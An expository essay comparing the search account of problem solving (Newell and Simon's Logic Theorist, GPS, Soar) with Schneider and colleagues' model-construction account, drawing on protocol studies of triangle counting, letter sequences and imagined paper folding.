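# Constructing versus searching: two accounts of how general intelligence solves problems

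## Search through a problem space: the standard account

In psychology and artificial intelligence, problem solving means getting from a given situation to a desired one without already knowing how. Researchers have described it in two main ways. In the better-known account, the solver searches through possible situations step by step until one meets the goal. In the other, the solver spends most of its effort building a usable representation of the problem, and the steps follow from it.

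Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw developed the search account in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted a theory of human thinking exact enough to run on a computer, and the programs they wrote to test it were among the first in artificial intelligence. Their approach dominated the psychology of problem solving for almost forty years.

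### The terms, on one small puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and its smallest interesting version has three disks of different sizes. All three start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to peg C one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

A *state* is one complete arrangement of the disks. Because size fixes the order on each peg, three letters are enough to describe a state, giving the pegs of the small, medium and large disks in that order. The start is AAA. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An *operator* is an allowed step that turns one state into another. In this puzzle, it moves the top disk on one peg to another peg that is empty or has a larger disk on top. The *goal test* is whether the state is CCC. The *problem space* is the set of states that a solver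 can reach from the start by applying the operators, together with the goal test. Here, all 27 states are reachable. *Search* means generating and testing states, or whole candidate solutions, until one passes.

The shortest solution takes seven moves.

| Move | Disk | From and to | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | A to C | CAA |
| 2 | medium | A to B | CBA |
| 3 | small | C to B | BBA |
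| 4 | large | A to C | BBC |
| 5 | small | B to A | ABC |
| 6 | medium | B to C | ACC |
| 7 | small | A to C | CCC |

No solution takes fewer than seven moves. The large disk must move at least once, and when it does, both smaller disks must be on the peg it isn't moving from or to. Moving two disks from one peg to another takes at least three moves, and the player has to do this twice, before and after the large disk moves, so the minimum is 3 + 1 + 3. This proof doesn't require searching the 27 states, which matters where the two accounts conflict.

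A blind searcher has a harder time. Three moves are legal in 24 of the states, but only two are legal in the three states with the full stack on one peg. This gives 1,086 different sequences of seven legal moves from the start, only one of which ends at CCC. A rule against moving the same disk twice in a row reduces these to 2⁴ = 16, including the solution. The small disk then moves on every odd turn and only one move is allowed on each even turn, so the only choice is where the small disk goes on turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.

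Such a rule is a *heuristic*. It picks which state or operator to try next but doesn't guarantee success. The one above happens to be safe, but an equally sensible-sounding rule, "prefer the move that puts more disks on C", goes wrong on the fifth turn, when it moves the small disk straight onto C, where it blocks the medium one.

### Why blind search fails

A computer can easily list every state of a puzzle with three disks, but most problems have far too many states for that. If every state offers *b* choices and the solution lies *d* steps away, a blind searcher faces *b*ᵈ paths. With 10 choices at each of 12 steps, that is 10¹², or a trillion. A machine checking a million paths a second would need eleven and a half days. Six more steps would raise that to about 30,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine a thousand times as fast gets only three steps deeper in the same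 time.

Suppose a heuristic discards all but 2 of the 10 choices at each step. The number of 12-step paths falls to 2¹², or 4,096. The growth is still exponential, though, and at 40 steps there are again about a trillion paths. Such a heuristic lets a search go deeper, but whether it goes deep enough depends on the problem.

### The Logic Theorist

The first program to put these ideas to work was the Logic Theorist of 1956. It looked for proofs in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and it took its axioms and theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described four methods, all of which start from the theorem to be proved:

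- Substitution looks for a known theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment, given a target B, looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and makes A the new problem.
- Forward chaining, given a target "a implies c" and a known theorem "a implies b", makes "b implies c" the new problem.
- Backward chaining uses a known "b implies c" and makes "a implies b" the new problem.

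The worked example is the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", but the program would then have to prove p by itself, which it can't do because p is not true in general. Chaining then finds "p implies (p or p)" among the known theorems, which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. This is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

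To limit dead ends, the Logic Theorist computed a rough description of each expression (its number of levels, distinct variables and variable places) before attempting a substitution, and tried only theorems whose description matched. About one theorem in ten passed this test. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

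The program attempted the first 52 theorems of the treatise's second chapter in order and proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. The order mattered because the program could use earlier theorems in later proofs. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, but when the experimenters added one earlier theorem, 2.03, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. All three runs used the same rules of inference and differed only in which results the program could apply them to. People respond to hints in much the same way, which the experimenters took as evidence that the program resembled a human solver.

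The first version never ran on a computer in its own day. Simon's wife and children, with some graduate students, carried out its instructions by hand. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) repaired the published code and ran it on a computer, where it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. They let the program use every earlier theorem, including any it had failed to prove, and kept the original limit, which stops it from taking up new subproblems after about fifty attempts at substitution. Forty proofs within so small a limit are good evidence that the program's success depended more on selection than on computing speed. The original program could not have proved one theorem, 2.13, however long it ran, because that theorem lay outside the closure of the operators, meaning everything that applying them repeatedly could produce.

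Psychologists had long argued over whether people solve problems by trial and error or by insight, a sudden grasp of how the parts of a problem fit together. In their 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues argued that this debate rested on a confusion. They held that all trial and error happens in some space of possible solutions, and that approaching a problem "meaningfully" is having a strategy that limits the search to a smaller part of that space or reaches a solution early. On this view, insight is search with good selection. This account fits the Logic Theorist well, but it less clearly fits a person who has been searching the wrong space altogether.

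### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist could do only logic. To find out what was general in it, Newell, Shaw and Simon asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems and studied the records. These protocol studies gave them the main method of their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes GPS, which kept the problem-solving method separate from the task. The user defined the objects and the operations on them, and the program supplied the method.

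That method is *means-ends analysis*, and it runs in a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Choose an operator that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator is applicable, apply it and go back to the first step. If something stands in its way, make the removal of the obstacle a subgoal and treat that subgoal in the same manner.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the largest misplaced disk can be treated as the most important difference. The large disk is on A and should be on C. The relevant operator moves it there, but the two smaller disks are on top of it. The medium disk must therefore go to B, which first requires moving the small disk to C. Nothing blocks that move, so it becomes move 1. The medium disk can then go to B (move 2). The small disk now blocks the large disk from C, so the small disk goes to B (move 3) and the large disk goes to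 C (move 4). The next difference is the medium disk. The small disk moves off it to A (move 5), the medium disk goes to C (move 6), and the small disk follows (move 7).

There were no wrong turns because "largest misplaced disk first" is an excellent way to order the differences. Someone has to decide which differences count and in what order, and the three steps include no way to make that choice. Had the difference been "number of disks not yet on C", the same loop would have gone wrong at move 5, as the bad heuristic did.

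GPS solved the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles that its users could state with this precision. Problems from ordinary life had too many paths for it to search.

### The heuristic search hypothesis

Newell and Simon used their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, to turn two decades of such programs into a general law. The law concerns "physical symbol systems", which are machines or brains that store structures made of symbols and transform them into others. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that such a system solves problems by searching, generating candidate structures and altering them step by step until one of them is a solution. They offered this as a generalisation from experience and said they had no proof of it.

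Newell and Simon address a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: how can anyone look for what they do not know, and how would they recognise it if they found it? Their answer is that a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. A chess player can recognise checkmate without having a procedure that directly produces winning moves. The solver generates candidates until one passes the test. A solver does better than chance only if the solutions form some pattern in the space and the generator can detect that pattern and respond to it. If solutions were scattered at random, no solver could be more intelligent than another.

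Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator would propose numbers and try each one. A better one compares the equation with the form "X = something" and removes what does not belong, subtracting CX and B from both sides and then dividing by (A − C). This gives X = (D − B)/(A − C), provided that A and C differ. They counted this as search with a branching factor of one. If a derivation with no alternatives counts as search, then almost any orderly process does. That makes the account hard to refute, which is slightly worrying, and the interesting question becomes where the good generator came from.

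They knew that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time might grow trees of a million branches, while the strongest grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. Under the heading "Intelligence Without Much Search", the lecture lists three ways to reduce search.

A solver can use information outside the place where it found it. A chess program that finds a weakness in one position typically has to find it again in thousands of related positions. If it could trace the weakness to the move that caused it, it could predict the same weakness in every position that follows from that move.

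Recognition also reduces the need for search. A chess master has stored on the order of 50,000 patterns, by the lecture's estimate, each tied to suitable actions, and so sees a promising move where a beginner has to work one out. Much of the field was moving toward relying more on knowledge and less on search. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982) lists "search versus knowledge" among the disputes of 1965 to 1980 and calls it an apparent paradigm shift.

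The last is to choose a better representation. In Newell and Simon's example, a solver has to cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners with dominoes, or show that it can't be done. Trying every arrangement is impractical, but the colours of the squares provide a short proof. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon suggested that discovering such an argument might still require search, only through a space of possible representations instead of possible solutions. They added that the process of finding and judging representations was largely unexplored.

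### Soar: search that turns into recognition

Soar is the most developed descendant of these programs. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version in 1982, and *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) describes Soar as still an active field of research. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms meant to underlie all of a mind's activity. It combines search and stored knowledge, the first two of the lecture's concerns.

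*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes Soar's decision cycle. Soar's long-term memory holds rules that add information when the situation meets their conditions. On each cycle, every rule that fits the situation fires, and some rules add preferences, such as that one operator is acceptable or that another is better. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to make one decision, about which problem space to use, which state to work from, which operator to apply or which state results. All activity in Soar therefore takes place in problem spaces.

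Sometimes the preferences do not determine a choice, because no option remains acceptable or several look equally good. In Soar, either case is an *impasse*, a broader sense of the word than the everyday one of having nothing left worth trying. The architecture treats every impasse as a lack of knowledge and sets up a subgoal, with its own problem space, to resolve it. For instance, at the start of the Tower of Hanoi, a Soar program without special knowledge would find two legal moves and no reason to prefer either. In the subgoal, it could simulate each move to see where it led.

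When the subgoal yields a result, Soar stores a new rule that links the relevant conditions before the impasse to that result, a process called *chunking*. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires and produces in one step what previously took many, so the impasse does not arise. Because the rule includes only the relevant conditions, it can also apply in situations that differ in other ways. Chunking gives the search account a plausible explanation of why experts search less, which is that they can use rules stored from earlier searches.

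### What the account leaves open

Chunking starts from a problem space, and the rules in memory must already be able to propose a suitable one. A programmer has usually written those rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) instead uses language models to write Soar's rules from ordinary-language descriptions of problems such as the water jug puzzle. The language models then set up the problem space, and Soar's own mechanisms do not account for how they do it.

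From the beginning, the standard account has left open where a problem space comes from. In October 1955, as Moews and Shrager recount, Newell, Simon and Shaw decided to work on geometry but soon switched to symbolic logic to avoid the difficulty of simulating diagrams and visual perception. Whitehead and Russell had already written down the objects and rules of logic. Similarly, before anyone can count 27 states in the Tower of Hanoi, someone has to decide that the position of the disks matters, that their colour and weight do not, and that a disk in mid-air is not a state. In their lecture, Newell and Simon conceded that how a system arrives at a problem space and its operators in a concrete case was a question "still very much on the frontier".

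A defender of the search account can reply that choosing a representation is itself a search, one level up. That may be right, but the reply is incomplete until someone specifies the states of that higher space, the operators that lead from one representation to another, and how a solver recognises a good representation before solving the problem with it. The defender can also fairly demand that any successor specify its mechanisms as exactly as a program and show that they are sufficient for complex tasks. The Gestalt psychologists, who explained problem solving by the restructuring of a situation, did not do either for their mechanisms.

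In one version of the rival account, proposed in 2013, solving a problem consists mostly of building a model of the situation, a step the standard account leaves out. On this view, the solver assembles a small, temporary model from remembered parts and rebuilds it when it fails.

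## The construction proposal and the studies behind it

That version came from four cognitive scientists at the universities of Osnabrück and Vienna. In *Model Construction in General Intelligence*, Schneider, Abdel-Fattah and colleagues (2013) started from Newell and Simon's Turing lecture and proposed that parts of AI research should turn from search to model construction. They based their case on four theses and two protocol studies, and offered no program or statistics.

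The construction proposal was meant to explain how people solve problems while considering so little. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz program Watson both worked through enormous amounts of data to reach a result. Neither could have started on the other's task, because Deep Blue couldn't read a quiz clue and Watson couldn't read a chess position. The comparison is dated, because a single language model can now take in both, but that doesn't settle the question about people.

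Schneider and colleagues borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr. A fly buzzes at the window, and John picks up a newspaper. Readers see at once that John means to swat the fly. If they knew only about the newspaper, they would expect him to sit down and read it. The situation as a whole settles which use of the newspaper matters, so readers don't test each possible use. On this account, a situation depends on what the surroundings present, what the solver can draw on from memory, and the "aspect", meaning the goal or interest the solver brings to it.

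The four theses say what a generally intelligent solver does:

1. People constantly build and rebuild a model of their situation out of structures they remember, under the conditions of the problem as they perceive it.
2. Building the model ties these structures together and ranks them in a temporary hierarchy.
3. One dominant structure, which corresponds to the aspect, sets the ranking.
4. Problem solving works on this model. The solver carries out what the model suggests and discovers whether it holds or runs into trouble.

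The solver builds a *situation model*, whose dominant, top-level idea is the *directing structure*. When someone uses a newspaper to swat a fly, the directing structure is swatting, so the model includes the newspaper's length and stiffness but not what is printed in it. A situation model therefore never includes everything a person knows about a concept. A directing structure can be as simple as a triangle or a loop. It determines which details the solver builds next, and problems with those details can lead the solver to change or replace it.

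Much of this would fit into Soar, whose rules also respond to the whole current situation. But Soar's rules must already be able to propose the problem space, whereas on the construction account the solver has to build one on the spot from parts that aren't specific to any problem.

### Counting triangles in an imagined figure

In one study, people listened to a description of a line figure, pictured it, and tried to count all its triangles. They found some easily but struggled to find the rest. One person reported losing the whole image. When the interviewer asked if they could still examine it, the person said yes, "but I have to build it up anew", for example by putting a diagonal back in. Schneider and colleagues found such remarks throughout their records.

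A square with both diagonals drawn is a simple figure of this kind. It contains eight triangles. The four small ones that meet at the centre are easy to see. Each of the other four is half of the square, bounded by two sides and a diagonal. To see one of these, a person has to ignore the other diagonal, which cuts the triangle in two. They may need that diagonal again for the next triangle, while remembering which triangles they have already counted.

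Counting the triangles in the figure is a small search problem. The figure has six lines, so there are 20 ways to choose three of them. A program can test each set of three and find the eight that enclose a triangle. There are 20 sets whether the counting is done on paper or in the head, so if it is harder in the head, the size of the search can't be the reason.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the states themselves. In a textbook problem space, a state is available as soon as a move leads to it. Here the solver has to build each state and keep it from fading, and a rebuilt figure may look new, so a fixed list of states describes the process badly. The solver uses the triangle as a directing structure, grouping lines that might form one and starting again with others if they don't.

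A search theorist can reasonably reply that the 20-candidate search would also have to redraw its diagonals if its memory held only a few lines and soon lost them. The reports can't distinguish such a program from a solver who constructs. They do show that a search model of this task needs a part that builds states, and that the model must count the effort this takes. That effort might explain most of what people find hard.

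In 1989 the psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah showed that people can discover new things in mental images. In one task, people imagined a letter Y, added a small circle at the bottom and a horizontal line halfway up, and turned the result upside down, which makes a stick figure. Schneider and colleagues say that their own results conflict with this finding, which seems too strong. A stick figure is a familiar whole that people can match to memory, whereas the half-square triangles are parts that nobody has named. Arslan and Kominsky, in *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, also describe mental imagery as often lacking detail and coherence. Their description agrees with the triangle reports but doesn't rule out discoveries like the stick figure.

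### Continuing A, B, C, D, BA, BB

The other study examined how people work out a rule from examples. An interviewer wrote the sequence A, B, C, D, BA, BB on a tablet screen and asked people to continue it, with no further restrictions. Nobody told them that it was a number system. The sequence was counting in base 4, with A, B, C and D in place of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the six items stand for 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11.

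To get from one item to the next, the rule replaces the last symbol with the one that follows it in the order A, B, C, D. If the last symbol is already D, the rule changes it to A and then applies again to the symbol on its left. If there is no symbol on the left, the rule adds a B there. So D becomes BA, BD becomes CA, and DD becomes BAA. Changing D to A and moving left is a "carry", as in going from 9 to 10. Because the rule can call itself, it can generate endlessly many items from four symbols.

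Everyone continued with BC and BD. They saw a right-hand column running through A, B, C, D, with a new symbol in front after each run. By that pattern, the front symbol should also have started with A, but it started with B. One protocol records the problem as "AA is missing".

Nothing is missing from the number system. A is zero, so AA would be 00, a second name for the first item. But people who thought AA was missing had built a sensible model. Spreadsheet programs label the column after Z as AA, and with four letters the same scheme runs A, B, C, D, AA, AB. This is a consistent way to count in which A stands for one, but the BA on the screen contradicted it.

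Subjects dealt with the contradiction in four main ways. One subject wrote out three of them as separate branches on the screen. The first was to make the gap part of the pattern, so that a symbol went missing at regular intervals. The second was to start again with the next letters of the alphabet. The third was to put the problem off, but this later ran into a loop. The fourth, which also appears in other protocols, was to see a pyramid. The table compares the readings that have a clear continuation with the true rule.

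| Reading | What comes after BD | What becomes of the missing AA |
|---|---|---|
| Number system | CA, CB, CC, CD, DA and so on to DD, then BAA | It is another name for A |
| New letters | E, F, G, H, then FE, FF and so on | The gap stays, and EE is missing too |
| Loop | Eventually AA, AB, AC, AD, and then BA again | It turns up late and closes a circle |
| Pyramid | C_A, C_B, C_C, C_D, with the middle place open | The A at the top of the pyramid fills the gap |

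The pyramid best shows what Schneider and colleagues mean by a directing structure. The subjects who built it attended to how the strings grow longer. The first row has one symbol and the second has two, so the third should have three. Down the right-hand side, A, B, C, D repeats in every row. Down the sloping left-hand side, the rows begin with A, B, C and D in turn, which accounts for the A that had seemed missing. One subject traced the right side with a vertical gesture and the left with a diagonal one. Another called the figure a triangle, and a third thought of splitting atoms.

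The pyramid gives instructions for the two edges and leaves the middle blank. It is wrong as an account of the sequence, because it runs out of symbols after the row that begins with D and so can't count forever. Even with every possible symbol in the middle, it allows only 16 strings of three symbols, while the number system has 48. It still solved its builders' problem, and they could tell from it what to work out next.

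The person with the loop was closer to the truth than the label suggests. After noticing that AA, AB, AC and AD led back to BA, he tried to fit the opening A, B, C and D into the circle by treating them as two-symbol strings that begin with an invisible "nil-symbol". If he had identified that symbol with A, the first four items would have become AA, AB, AC and AD, completing a two-wheel counter that returns to its start after DD. Adding a third wheel, and then a fourth, would have turned the counter into the number system.

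In these protocols, a decision about detail, such as postponing the missing AA, could turn a straight sequence into a loop. A new overall figure, such as the pyramid, could then determine the details. Schneider and colleagues call this "mutual modification" and count it among the essential properties of construction.

But three branches side by side on a screen also look very much like search. The subject generated candidates and could compare them, and a defender of Newell and Simon would add that three is just a small number of candidates. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the subject generated these three. If writing any letter next counts as an operator, the task allows four choices at every place even without new letters, and nearly all the resulting strings never occurred to anyone. Each branch followed from a way of seeing the first eight items. The construction account is about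 where those ways of seeing come from, but it describes the process more than it explains the mechanism.

### Selz and Wiener

In both studies, people carried out a model until it failed, rebuilt it along very similar lines, and tried again. Schneider and colleagues connect this with the German psychologist Otto Selz, who described *Komplexergänzung*, or complex completion, in the early twentieth century. For Selz, a task is like a form with a blank in it. Someone who has to name a more general term for "newspaper" already has in mind the relation and one of the two things it connects, and thinking consists of filling in the other. Selz was arguing against the view that thoughts simply follow one another by association, while Schneider and colleagues use his idea to argue against the search account. On their reading, the solver tries to fulfil a directive that comes from the first model,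 and in doing so makes something that did not exist before.

The link to Selz doesn't favour either account. Schneider and colleagues know his theory from a summary by Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied chess and whose work Newell and Simon valued highly. Simon later wrote about Selz as a forerunner of his own approach. A blank with conditions on what may fill it also fairly describes a goal test, which is used in search.

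The 2013 paper draws only slightly on Oswald Wiener, an Austrian writer and theorist of thinking. Schneider and colleagues cite his 2006 essay *Humbug* for a warning that two things may seem alike at first, but the analogy can fail when someone tries to work out how their parts correspond. Wiener's influence on the group's methods seems larger. His psychology of thought relied on self-observation, and a 2015 German volume on it includes a chapter by the philosopher Cornell Schreiber, who had observed himself constructing a folded sheet of paper in his mind. The group's next task also used folded paper.

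### Designers, and programs that build themselves

Willemien Visser, a cognitive psychologist at the French research institute INRIA, had reached a similar position through work outside the laboratory. She had spent some twenty years studying how professionals design software, machines and industrial products. Visser (2007) argues in *Designing as Construction of Representations* that designers make, transform and evaluate representations of a thing until one is concrete and precise enough to build the thing from. Designing involves problem solving, in her view, but calling it that misses most of what designers do.

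Visser's main opponent is Simon. In 1973 he argued that an ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, needs one extra stage, in which the solver gives the problem a structure before solving it by the usual methods. He granted that "much problem solving effort is directed at structuring problems" and only a fraction at solving them afterwards. In saying so he conceded a good deal to the construction account, which came forty years later. Visser objects that the two stages don't exist, because field studies show designers reinterpreting and restructuring the problem from beginning to end.

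Visser also doubts that the standard methods would work. Means-ends analysis requires comparing the present state with the goal, but a designer often has no complete goal. Even when both exist, they may be hard to compare because one is a rough sketch and the other a list of requirements. Newell and Simon attributed much of an expert's skill to recognition, but interesting design ideas often come from a distant field, and the designer's memory is unlikely to hold a ready link between that field and the present problem. The hard part is seeing the problem in a way that brings the distant case to mind, though Visser agrees that what follows is a matter of recognition.

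Designers also use something like directing structures. Several studies found that they settle early on a "primary generator", a few simple objectives that produce the core of a solution, and then stick to it. The pyramid and the loop were therefore probably more than by-products of an odd laboratory task. But a designer who commits to a central idea too early may never consider a better one, a drawback that Schneider and colleagues hardly discuss.

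Visser lists six things a designer can do to a representation: copy it, add to it, break it into more detail, make it more concrete, modify it or replace it with another. A search theorist can fairly describe these as operators on a space of representations. But without an account of when a designer applies each one, the list is neither a search model nor a theory of construction.

Visser reports a comparison of two design teams by Valkenburg and Dorst, who sorted the teams' activity into naming the relevant things, framing the problem, making moves, and reflecting on them. The successful team spent 73 per cent of its time on moves and 3 per cent on naming, while the unsuccessful team spent 39 per cent on moves and 49 per cent on naming. Both spent about 3 or 4 per cent on framing, but the successful team went through five frames and the other had just one. Visser counts every move that alters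 a sketch as construction, and by that measure construction took up most of the time. If construction means only framing, it was a small share of the work, although a change of frame may have mattered a great deal. Whether building a representation is most of a designer's work therefore depends heavily on what counts as building, and two teams are too few to settle the question even under one definition.

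Schneider and colleagues also name an ally in AI, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) contrasts two ways of making intelligent systems. "Constructionist" developers build them by hand, module by module. His examples include software for Honda's ASIMO robot and an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. Some of his own systems had more than 80 modules, and every one depended on data formats a programmer had fixed in advance. He argues that such systems can't reorganise themselves, so they can't learn as wholes. A "constructivist" system would generate its own code and grow its own architecture. *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014) introduces one attempt, AERA, which expands its capabilities by reconfiguring itself.

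Thórisson's proposal is less closely related to that of Schneider and colleagues than the shared word suggests. Thórisson says that he is concerned with methods of development and that his argument doesn't depend on what kind of system the mind is. A program that wrote its own code could still solve every problem by search. Like Schneider and colleagues, though, he suspects that a system will stay narrow if its makers fix all its parts and connections beforehand.

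### Folding a sheet of paper in the head

The triangle and letter studies showed people changing their models over a short period of work. Angerer and Schreiber (2017), in *Investigating Representational Dynamics in Problem Solving*, designed a task to force such changes repeatedly. A person imagines cross-folding a sheet of paper, halving it repeatedly with each crease at right angles to the one before. The person learns only afterward that they must also draw the pattern of edges on each side of the folded packet. Each new round adds a fold.

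Their paper analyses the task and predicts how people will approach it, but it reports no experiment. The analysis is still worth following in detail because it describes one problem in three quite different ways, and readers can check it on paper.

After two folds the packet has six sides. The front and back are plain rectangles, and the other four sides are narrow. One narrow side is the latest crease, which looks like a single line, and the side opposite it is a "double V", two bent figures side by side. The other two narrow sides, also opposite each other, are a plain V, which is a line bent once, and a "nested V", which is one bent figure inside another. Each further fold makes the new sides out of the old ones in a fixed way.

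| Side after the new fold | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Crease | The new fold makes it |
| V | The old crease, bent in half |
| Double V | The old V and the old nested V, side by side |
| Nested V | The old double V, bent in half |

Most people will start by imagining folding the sheet by hand. This requires no knowledge of the table and works for one or two folds. Angerer and Schreiber expect trouble at the third, where a person has to fold a double V in half and picture the resulting nested V. A single fold changes each side differently, so the person must imagine it repeatedly, attending to a different side each time. The triangles posed the same difficulty, but here the figure also grows with every fold.

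People can avoid this difficulty by not picturing some of the sides. Someone may notice that the crease and the plain V look the same after every fold, and that the double V is just two known figures placed next to each other. They can then apply these rules without picturing the packet. But someone using rules can also put the wrong two sides together and describe a packet that no paper could form, a mistake that picturing can catch. Angerer and Schreiber therefore expect people to use both methods for most of the task, checking one against the other.

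Eventually even the rules become unwieldy, because the figures have too many lines to draw or remember. The next step in the analysis is a code that lists what appears at the open end of a side, with 0 for a loose edge, 1 for an edge that loops back on itself, 2 for two loops one inside the other, and so on. For example, a plain V is written as 0, 0.

After the second fold, the double V consists of two plain Vs. The third fold bends the pair in half, bringing its two ends together. One end has four loose edges and the other has two loops, so the new nested V is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. At its closed end, four lines now bend round, one inside the other, which makes a 4. The fourth fold puts a plain V beside this figure. The fifth bends both in half, again bringing the ends together. The open end gives 0, 0 and then 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the closed end gives 4 and 1. The result is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0,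 1, 1, 4, 1, which is the code that Angerer and Schreiber give for one version of this side after five folds.

This procedure is recursive, like the carry in the letter sequence, because it applies the same steps to its own last results. It also makes new facts easy to find. With each fold, the number of lines that bend together in the nested V runs 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 14, and each number after the second is two more than double the one two places earlier. Someone who has found this pattern can work out that the eighth fold will have 30 such lines without imagining any paper.

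It is hard to say where a search theorist would locate the problem space in this task. There are 2,048 ways to fold a sheet five times and 64 different results, but listing them all would not help a person draw any of them. In the picture, a state is an imagined object and the operator is a hand movement, while in the code, a state is a string of digits and the operator rearranges strings. The instructions for the Tower of Hanoi specify the states and moves. Angerer and Schreiber deliberately left their instructions vague so that people would have to find these for themselves, and they doubt that anyone working on the task keeps to one stable space for long.

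*Where do problem spaces come from?* (Angerer, 2022) describes an exploratory case study in which pairs of participants worked on the folds over several days without external aids, while Angerer filmed them and traced their gestures and metaphors. *On the Gradual Construction of Complex Abstract Representations in Spatial Problem Solving* (Angerer, 2021) had already drawn a theory from these pairs. In this theory, people begin with gestures that resemble the object, such as hands held like a folded sheet. As the folds multiply, hands can no longer imitate the whole object, so people imitate one part and let it stand for the rest. This gesture leaves out so much that it can remind them of something quite unlike paper. They then adopt a metaphor that resembles the gesture but may not resemble the folded paper. They can elaborate this metaphor and find further ways to represent the folds.

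This is the group's most specific account of where a directing structure comes from. It also answers Visser's puzzle about distant analogies, since people produce the cue that prompts their memory by simplifying what they already have. Newell and Simon could call the last step recognition, but they left out the earlier steps, in which people make the thing they will recognise. The evidence is a qualitative reading of video, though, so it can't show that the gestures led to the metaphors. People might have thought of the metaphor first and moved their hands to suit it. An experiment that kept some participants from gesturing would help to test whether the gestures matter.

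Angerer (2023) expanded the argument into a book, *Representational Change and the Use of Metaphors in Problem Solving*, and blamed the field's methods for the neglect of the question. One of the book's central chapters follows a single case of learning to represent folds. Tenbrink and Taylor (2015) provide some independent support for the general picture in *Conceptual Transformation and Cognitive Processes in Origami Paper Folding*, which analysed what people said while they folded origami from instructions. Participants typically read a step, reformulated it, reconceptualised it and evaluated the result, and they used a wide range of spatial concepts when reconceptualising. They had to work out what the instructions were describing even though they were handling real paper.

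### Restating construction as search

The evidence for the 2013 proposal is thin. Schneider and colleagues don't say how many people took part in either study, and they quote the protocols that illustrate their points. The letter study was Schneider's master's thesis. Much of the later work involves the same people. Angerer was an author in both 2013 and 2017, and Schneider helped with the second analysis. These limits don't make the observations doubtful, and studying a few detailed protocols is a reasonable way to find out what a theory has to explain. Newell and Simon also worked from protocols, but they then wrote programs and compared the traces with what people had said, which Schneider and colleagues did not do.

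They also did not test a search model on their tasks, although there was a suitable program to build on. In the early 1960s Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had written a program that continued letter series by looking for relations such as "same" and "next" between the letters. An adapted version might well have produced the linear reading of A, B, C, D, BA, BB and had trouble with the missing AA. A real test would have been whether it could also produce a pyramid, which is much less clear.

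Schneider and colleagues grant that most of their ideas "can also be cast in terms of search". A change in the hierarchy of a model could be described as a move to a different problem space, and a directing structure as a heuristic. In their own examples, "rows grow by one symbol" is a rule of thumb for choosing the next string, and the step from the pictured sheet to the code is a change of problem space. Other researchers had already extended the standard account by adding more spaces to search, such as one for hypotheses and one for experiments.

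They still prefer construction because the word "search" leads people to assume that the whole space already exists and that the only remaining difficulty is getting through it efficiently. In their studies, setting up the space was hard work and could not be separated from working out how to move through it. The pyramid supplied both the strings and their order at once. The folding code described the last fold in a way that made the next one easy to calculate.

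That is a good reason to study something that search theorists had neglected, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Showing that would require the two accounts to predict different behaviour. They might differ on what people do after a failure. If people build solutions, they should keep the directing structure and repair the details around it, even when a quite different reading would be simpler. They should also slow down as the number of parts they must hold together increases, whatever the size of the space. A search model could imitate both effects if someone gave it a computationally demanding way of making states and a preference for the old ones, but it would then contain most of what Schneider and colleagues were asking for. They trace the misleading picture of a ready-made space to the assumption that a system already has whatever knowledge its operators could eventually produce.

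## Whether a system knows everything its operators can reach

That assumption is easier to judge with an exact definition of what a system's operators can produce. For a set of starting items, S, and a set of operators, the *closure* of S under the operators is the smallest set that contains S and every result of applying the operators to its own members.

The closure can be built in rounds. Let C₀ be S, and let each later set Cₖ₊₁ be Cₖ plus everything that one step makes from members of Cₖ. The closure is the union of all these sets. For example, suppose the only starting item is the number 1. One operator doubles any number, and the other subtracts 3 from any number greater than 3.

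| Round | New numbers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5, 16 |
| 5 | 10, 13, 32 |
| 6 | 7, 20, 26, 29, 64 |

The closure is every positive whole number that is not a multiple of 3. The numbers 3, 6 and 9 will never appear, because neither operator can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is. The other numbers can all be reached by doubling and then subtracting 3. For example, doubling up to 32 and then subtracting 3 seven times gives 11, because 32 and 11 leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

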